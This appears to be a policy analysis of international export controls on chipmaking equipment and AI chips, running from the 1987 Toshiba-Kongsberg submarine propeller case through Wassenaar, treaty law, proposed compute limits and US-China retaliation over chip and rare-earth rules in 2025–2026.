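The US government stopped overlooking them in 1987, after learning that companies in Japan and Norway had helped the Soviet navy make submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker about half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, had refused a Soviet request for advanced milling machines in the mid-1970s. The French company Ratier-Forest then apparently filled the order. When Soviet officials asked again in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

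This account comes from an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned, and Toshiba had reason to blame a rival. But the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police also found widespread selling, with French, British, Italian and West German firms selling the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Norwegian controls over ten years. As Simmons found with the IMF's rules, a breach by one member seems to have made the next more likely.

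The Soviet navy wanted quieter propellers because the American spy John Walker had revealed how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their noise. A Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine. Under contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine supplied four milling machines for $17.4 million. They could move along nine axes at once and shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled the machines.

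COCOM's rules forbade sales of machine tools with three or more axes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for simpler equipment. The equipment went to a Leningrad shipyard, where Kongsberg employees restored the machines' full capabilities, The Christian Science Monitor reports. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines, labelled as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

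Neither country's licensing officials noticed the sales. According to Japanese officials, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager, Kazuo Kumagai, threatened in December 1985 to reveal them unless someone paid him, and wrote to COCOM when no one paid. Pentagon officials said they had worked out what happened from a series of clues. The Japanese ministry's first investigation failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory's furnaces. The truth came out only in the spring of 1987, after the allegations had reached the press and the ministry sent in the police.

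The criminal penalties were small. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. The court convicted them only of supplying parts and software after the machines were sold, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale had expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

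The Japanese government also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London puts the cost at more than $100 million, over three and a half times what the company had charged for the eight machines. That figure seems to measure lost sales. At a 10% profit margin, the company would have lost about $10 million in profit, less than the price of the first four machines.

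The president of Toshiba Machine resigned over the scandal, as did the chairman and president of its parent company, although Toshiba's inquiry found that the parent had not taken part. C. Itoh, the trading house that handled the exports, lost the right to sell machine tools to communist countries for three months. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and stopped all support for the equipment it had delivered.

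A member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and Congress considered banning Toshiba's imports for up to five years, which could have cost the company $2.8 billion a year. The sanctions imposed in December 1988 were much milder. CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* reproduces the order, which barred US government agencies for three years, with some exceptions, from buying from the two subsidiaries that had made the sales or from their parent companies. Only the subsidiaries also lost access to the rest of the American market.

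Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. But Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, and employees who visited the shipyard said they had seen a "very twisted propeller" in production. If the Soviet navy already had good enough machines, stopping Toshiba would have made less difference than the larger estimates imply.

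Japan's membership in the regime helped because Japanese police could question employees and arrest executives. As a speaker at the Heritage Foundation said, "Our law does not reach to Japan. Only Japanese law does." American investigators have no such help from Chinese police when smuggled chips reach Shenzhen.

COCOM membership had done less to prevent the sales. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, and Japan had 34 inspectors for COCOM's rules. The US licensing office had 488 staff. Afterwards, Japan promised to expand its team to 80 and raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. It also gave its trade ministry explicit power to restrict exports for international security, according to the US National Academies. Norway proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten.

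### The Wassenaar Arrangement

COCOM closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale of a listed item. If one member refuses a sale of a sensitive item and another approves essentially the same sale within three years, the second only has to notify the others. Under Wassenaar, a competitor can openly make the kind of sales that Cyril Bath's French competitor had to hide from COCOM.

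Wassenaar kept the rule that members must agree unanimously to change the lists, which had made COCOM slow to add controls, but dropped the veto that had let COCOM block sales. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, other members have had to seek Russia's agreement to new controls on technology they want to keep from it.

Some members now coordinate outside the Arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment, and exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, such as Japan and Britain. Coordinating this way is faster than waiting for consensus, and the exemption gives other governments a reason to adopt the same rules.

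The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists include some powerful computers, but its members never adopted the American thresholds for AI chips. A member could approve the sale of chips above those thresholds to China without breaking any commitment under the Arrangement, though it would anger the United States.

### Smaller groupings

Countries that supply chipmaking machines have cooperated more closely because there are so few such countries. When the United States restricted exports of its own machines in October 2022, Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* warned that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could produce substitutes within months. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines from China, and that September it also restricted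 exports of some older ones.

Chinese companies had time to prepare, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. But the Dutch and Japanese controls closed a route that would have stayed open if only American companies had refused to sell.

These controls don't require either country to restrict finished AI chips or rented computing power. Lawfare noted in 2022 that no other country controlled the chips, so the United States had to apply its own law to chips made in Taiwan. Datasection, the company that rented 15,000 B200s to Tencent, is Japanese. Japan evidently accepted a norm against selling certain machines to China but had not extended it to computing power.

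A proposed American law, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would put more pressure on the machine suppliers. Chen explains in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that allies would have to align their equipment rules with American ones or risk unilateral US controls on their companies. This pressure might produce stricter rules faster than negotiation would.

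Pax Silica, a partnership that the US State Department launched in December 2025, has a broader scope and requires less of its members. Its declaration covers supply chains from minerals to AI data centres and includes a general commitment to protect sensitive technology, but sets no chip thresholds and requires no licences. Singapore was among the first to sign, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026. Despite its membership, Singapore was on the November 2026 list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

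| Arrangement | Legal force | Duty concerning AI chips or rented computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Voluntary | Control listed computers under national law, with no duty to refuse a sale |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Each country's own law | None |
| Pax Silica | Political declaration | No specific duty |
| MATCH Act | Proposed US law | None, since it concerns chipmaking machines |

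### What host countries gain

A host country can support controls on re-exports while doing little about foreign renters. Smuggled chips leave the country and may damage its access to future supplies, but the chips that foreigners rent stay in local data centres, which pay for land, electricity and staff.

Malaysia's rules fit this pattern. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but it requires no licence to import them and didn't make data centres disclose their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If a tenth of that half powered AI chips, it could run about 70,000 H100s, with twice the computing power covered by Tencent's contract with Datasection.

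In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia's government approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects, more than a third of all approved investment. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also reports a worst-case estimate by the bank CIMB that the new American rule could reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. CIMB assumed six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Such disruption would hurt the industry, but the lost growth would be small for an economy growing by about 5% a year.

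Malaysia's government quickly chose to cooperate. Its trade minister told data centres on 18 November to follow the rule, and a week later the second finance minister said, "We will comply." The government also promised to tell operators not to host or serve US-blacklisted companies. Yet on 10 November the trade minister had said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, partly because no foreign authority had asked for one. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking whether chips had left the country. The change suggests that American pressure and publicity had more effect than Malaysia's own monitoring.

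Singapore has less to lose from stricter controls on shipments. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips are used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country, and that Singapore could manage the effect on trade passing through it. He was more concerned about local companies and data centres that needed the chips.

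Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to get around them. Its investigators look for offences under Singaporean law, such as false declarations. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators gave it little help despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro.

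American-owned companies are exempt from the rule's new licence requirement for these countries, but their Malaysian and Singaporean competitors are not. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said he expected new projects to be delayed by months because lenders want to know when the chips will arrive. A host government may find compliance easier if American companies keep building there, but local companies bear more of the burden.

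Some operators in the region also have Chinese origins. GDS, a large Chinese data-centre company, set up the subsidiary now called DayOne in Singapore in 2022 and has since reduced its stake to 25%. Asia Times reports that DayOne has data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan and Finland. If only one of these countries restricted Chinese customers, a company like DayOne could offer them space in another. The American limit on rentals applies worldwide partly for this reason.

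Host companies may also have to choose between complying with American restrictions and complying with Chinese law. Okun and Viterale point out in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that China's Commerce Ministry warned in May 2025 that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate Chinese law. A Malaysian operator that drops Tencent to keep its supply of Nvidia chips might therefore face legal trouble in China.

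The UAE, like its company G42, has gained more from limiting its ties to China than it was likely to gain from keeping them. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and promised to align its security rules with American ones to prevent diversion. The new licence requirement for five other countries did not affect the UAE, because sellers already needed a licence to send advanced chips there. The limit on Chinese renters does apply to the UAE.

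### What treaties can require of outsiders

A formal treaty would bind its members more firmly than COCOM did, but it could not bind a country that refused to join. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates obligations for an outside state only if that state expressly accepts them in writing. A treaty's rules can also bind non-members by becoming customary international law. That usually requires states to follow the rules widely because they believe the law demands it, and no such practice exists for AI compute.

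Some treaties forbid their members to go around them. In Article XII of SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". So the Soviet Union could not lawfully have avoided its missile limits by stationing extra missiles under another government's name. But Article XII did not limit the missiles that Britain, France or China built for themselves. SALT II never formally entered into force because the US Senate did not approve it.

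A similar clause in a treaty on AI compute could stop a member from training a forbidden model in a non-member's data centre. To cover the routes that companies already use, the clause would also have to require members to control their own companies abroad. Otherwise, a government could comply while a private developer rented chips across the border.

Treaties can pressure outsiders by setting rules for how members treat them. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons, including non-members, unless international safeguards cover the material. If a treaty's members made nearly all the world's advanced chips, they could similarly agree not to sell them to non-members.

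If a member breaks the treaty, injured states may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. For example, in 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from using a smaller aircraft for the last leg of its flights to Paris. The United States prepared to suspend some of Air France's flights, and an arbitration tribunal accepted this as a proportionate response under the two countries' air agreement.

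The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions for countermeasures in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, be proportionate to the injury and not involve force. It should also be reversible where possible. Stopping chip deliveries meets this last condition fairly well, since the supplier can resume them.

States can take these countermeasures only against a state that has broken an obligation, and an outsider that trains an enormous model breaks no treaty. Members can still refuse to trade with it or invest in it, unless they have promised otherwise in another agreement. Similarly, COCOM's members had made no legally binding promise to each other, so the United States had to base its sanctions against Toshiba and Kongsberg on its own law.

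### International limits on AI compute

Proposals for an international limit go further than the American chip controls because they would restrict the leading developers too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could pause any training run above an agreed amount of compute. The system would combine restrictions built into chips, a worldwide register of chips and their users, and legal controls on production and export. The paper doesn't assume that the political will or all of the technology exists yet.

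Earlier regulatory proposals include two kinds of threshold, a total of 10²⁵ operations in a training run and a computing capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At peak speed, Tencent's 15,000 B200s could perform about 6.75 × 10¹⁹ eight-bit operations per second, a third below the capacity threshold. At 40% of that speed, they would pass 10²⁵ operations in a little over four days. An agreement that limited only capacity would allow this cluster to train continuously for years.

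The limit would also weaken over time, since at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, in two years an equally capable model would need an eighth of the compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel could regularly revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do. The panel would need the power to lower the threshold without every member's agreement, since otherwise the members could deadlock, as Wassenaar's have. But governments may be reluctant to join if the panel can later impose a limit they would have rejected.

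An outsider weakens the agreement more if it can make chips. If China joined along with the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, a country like Malaysia could stay out but would have trouble replacing the chips it already had. If China stayed out, it could keep training on chips from Huawei and SMIC. The members would then have a strong reason to withdraw, because they would be holding back their own developers while a competitor caught up.

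A state could also join and cheat, as Iraq did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it hid 1,000 H100s in a building too ordinary to identify from above and ran them at 40% of peak speed, it would pass 10²⁵ operations in about five months. With two more years of algorithmic progress, it could train an equally capable model in less than three weeks. This would be a clear breach, so other members could lawfully take countermeasures. But they would need good evidence, because countermeasures are themselves illegal if no breach occurred.

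## Retaliation and rules that their makers suspend

If a restricted actor's government controls something that the restricting state needs, it can withhold that until the state backs down, instead of finding a way around the restriction.

The cost model has so far counted only what a restriction costs the restricted actor. The state that imposes it has costs too, and should keep it only if

B > E + rL

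Let B be the value of a restriction to the state that imposes it, E the expense of administering it, r the probability that the target retaliates, and L the damage retaliation would do. Suppose B is 10, E is 1 and L is 30. If the chance of retaliation is 20%, the state's expected losses (E + rL) are 7, so the restriction is worth keeping. At 50% they are 16, and the state does better to drop it, even though the restricted actor's other routes are no better than before.

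### The Affiliates Rule and rare earths

China had used minerals against American chip controls before. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened those controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) puts China's share of the world's primary gallium at 99%. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals whose uses include strong magnets.

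On 30 September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often buy American goods through a legally separate, unlisted subsidiary. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together reach the threshold. The rule covers far more goods than the separate licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of advanced chips, but it applies only if an owner is on one of the American lists.

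China responded on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths. Some foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. The usual American threshold for foreign goods is 25%. Tan attributes the controls partly to the Affiliates Rule and partly to American tariffs. The threat was serious because China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs.

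President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, but on 30 October he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China suspended its restrictions on rare earths in return.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule about six weeks after it took effect. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and the notice announcing it provides for the rule's automatic return (Federal Register, 2025). BIS estimated that the suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications over the year. The estimate leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned without applying, which may be why the burden seems small for the size of the response it provoked.

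In late September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. BIS published nothing for several weeks, so companies were "left to assume" that the suspension would continue too, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS published the extension on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension, without changing the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension.

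The United States restricted the subsidiaries of listed companies in September 2025 and suspended the rule in November. Nothing about the subsidiaries had obviously changed in that time. The United States apparently suspended the rule because enforcing it had become too harmful to its own interests.

### China's laws against foreign restrictions

China can also penalise companies that obey American rules. It created a list of "unreliable" foreign entities in 2020, and in 2021 it adopted rules to block foreign laws and a law against foreign sanctions. In April 2026 it added two decrees, which Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) describes.

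Decree 834 lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones, and restrict their trade and investment. Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice declare a foreign measure improper and order companies not to carry it out. A company that disobeys may be put on a "malicious entity list" and face fines, frozen assets or a ban on receiving data. Chinese citizens and organisations harmed by such a measure may also sue those who enforce it, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

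Suppose a German company earns €2 million from a contract with a Chinese customer that American law forbids it to supply. If it keeps selling, it has a 10% chance of losing €40 million through American penalties and lost American business, an expected loss of €4 million. Ending the contract costs only €2 million, so the company ends it. But if ending it also brings a 5% chance of losing €60 million of business in China, the expected cost of ending it rises to €5 million, and the company does better to keep selling.

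Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) warns that ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions may trigger Chinese countermeasures. A company could reduce the risk by refusing sanctioned customers from the start, since it would then have no contract to end.

Even finding out who owns a customer may be risky. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of its customer must find out how large the share is or apply for a licence. But Decree 834 brings the collection of supply-chain information in China under closer scrutiny. It doesn't forbid ordinary checks, but it makes them riskier where they might break China's existing laws on data and national security.

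The European Union has had a blocking law since 1996 and extended it in 2018 to cover renewed American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total still gave up its Iranian gas project that year because it depended on American banks and investors. China can punish disobedience more severely than the EU could because many of the companies concerned sell to China or need its minerals, but it has much less leverage over companies that do no business there.

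China's first announced uses of Decree 835 were against the EU rather than the American chip rules. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice declared two European investigations unlawful, one into the security-scanner company Nuctech and one involving the retailer JD.com. Against the chip rules, the decree may be more useful as a threat than in use, because an order against companies that obey those rules could drive away suppliers China still needs.

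### The chips that China turned down

The US has also changed its policy without a threat from China. In May 2025, days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. According to BIS, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the rule "has never been enforced".

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. American officials hoped that selling older chips while withholding newer ones would slow China's efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The United States would also collect 25% on the chips as they passed through its territory.

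The January 2026 rule, which BIS issued to carry out this policy, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 doesn't. BIS considers each application individually if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

- The sale won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
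- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of those for use in the United States.
- The recipient will check its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

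The volume cap could still allow large exports to China. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, for example, it could send 500,000 to China. The cap also applies to each product separately, so it sets no fixed limit on China's total computing power.

The policy treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries more strictly than the company itself. Tencent could get case-by-case review for H200s in Shenzhen, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. This is odd if the aim is to control how the chips are used, because American officials have a better chance of inspecting a data centre in Malaysia than one in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the conditions are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

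By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so the approved chips would have supplied more than twice the computing power of Huawei's 2026 target for the Ascend 950PR.

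Most of these chips apparently never reached Chinese data centres. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that about ten companies had permission to buy but had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Officials reportedly feared that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. They had considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips.

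The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) relays two figures for Nvidia's shipments: $2.4 billion in H200 sales to China in its third quarter, and about 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips. Either most of the stranded chips didn't count as sales that quarter or one of the figures is wrong.

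On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. Bessent said that week that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions, and the January rule remains in force.

For much of 2026, Chinese policy limited H200 purchases more than American policy did, even though Chinese developers complain of a shortage of compute. The United States had banned chips, allowed them and banned them again, so the Chinese government had good reason not to let its companies depend on future American licences.

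### Waiting out a rule or trading it away

These reversals may lead companies to put off preparing for a rule. Suppose an exporter can spend $5 million to trace its customers' owners before the Affiliates Rule returns, or face $10 million in expected penalties if the rule returns and it hasn't prepared. If it thinks the rule has an 80% chance of returning, waiting costs $8 million on average, so it prepares. After two suspensions, it may put the chance at 40%. Waiting then costs $4 million on average, which is less than the cost of preparing, so it waits.

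In November, Trump said the United States could allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That may be soon enough for a bank or a hospital, but it is too late for a developer trying to match the leading laboratories, because their training compute would grow 32-fold in two and a half years at the recent rate.

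Wavering over a restriction may therefore lead suppliers to put off complying, because the restriction may disappear, while China invests in its own chips in case it comes back. Relaxing the restriction doesn't necessarily undo that investment, as the poor response to the H200 offer suggests.

On the other reading, a restriction is useful in bargaining because its maker can lift it, as the United States did in Busan to keep its access to rare earths. That exchange only partly supports this reading. To the extent that China imposed its October controls in response to the Affiliates Rule, the United States gave up a new restriction to remove a problem it had caused. The United States gained more if China would have imposed the controls anyway because of tariffs.

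Bargaining also conflicts with the security case for the rules. If a subsidiary might help build weapons, a promise to sell magnets doesn't make supplying it any safer. And if Beijing expects Washington to relax a rule anyway, perhaps because Nvidia wants the sales, it has little reason to offer anything in return.

Tan reports the argument that the United States can use the threat of cloud controls only once, since a threat can lose its value after it is carried out. The United States carried this one out in November 2026, when BIS limited foreign rentals. BIS can still loosen the limit by granting licences, so the United States keeps some leverage. But customers who have moved to Chinese chips in the meantime may not return, and an offer to restore their access would then win few concessions.

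China's control of minerals has the same weakness. When it cut off rare earths to Japan in a 2010 dispute over islands, Japan got about 90% of its supply from China. Japan invested in other sources and reduced the share to roughly 60%, but this took about a decade. American defence contractors will be barred from obtaining Chinese magnets from 1 January 2027, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). Until other suppliers can meet the demand, China can keep threatening to cut off supply.

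Congress could make American restrictions harder to trade away by putting them in a statute, but a president might still not enforce it. The law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American service took effect in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he negotiated a sale.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, on the day the remote-access rule took effect. Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two leaders had agreed. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip*, Trump had reportedly put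 off even tougher limits and told reporters he didn't think anyone would want to "insult China just before you get there".

The meeting produced no public change to either side's export controls. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a framework they had announced in May. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's account of the talks didn't mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce. It also reports that China's rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, so suspending the October controls had not restored normal supply.

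China held back from immediate retaliation. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who argued that Beijing needed to negotiate with the friendlier parts of the administration and avoid new rare-earth controls, because these would wreck the truce. The day before the extension, Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, as chief executive, with Trump's help.

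| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on mineral exports for US military use | In force |
| US limit on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies | In force |
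| US case-by-case review of H200 exports | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had extended a suspension but had not dismantled its export controls. China has since announced licence requirements, starting on 29 December, for exports of certain walking robots and their parts. It isn't clear whether these requirements are the countermeasures China threatened. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the Affiliates Rule was due to return.
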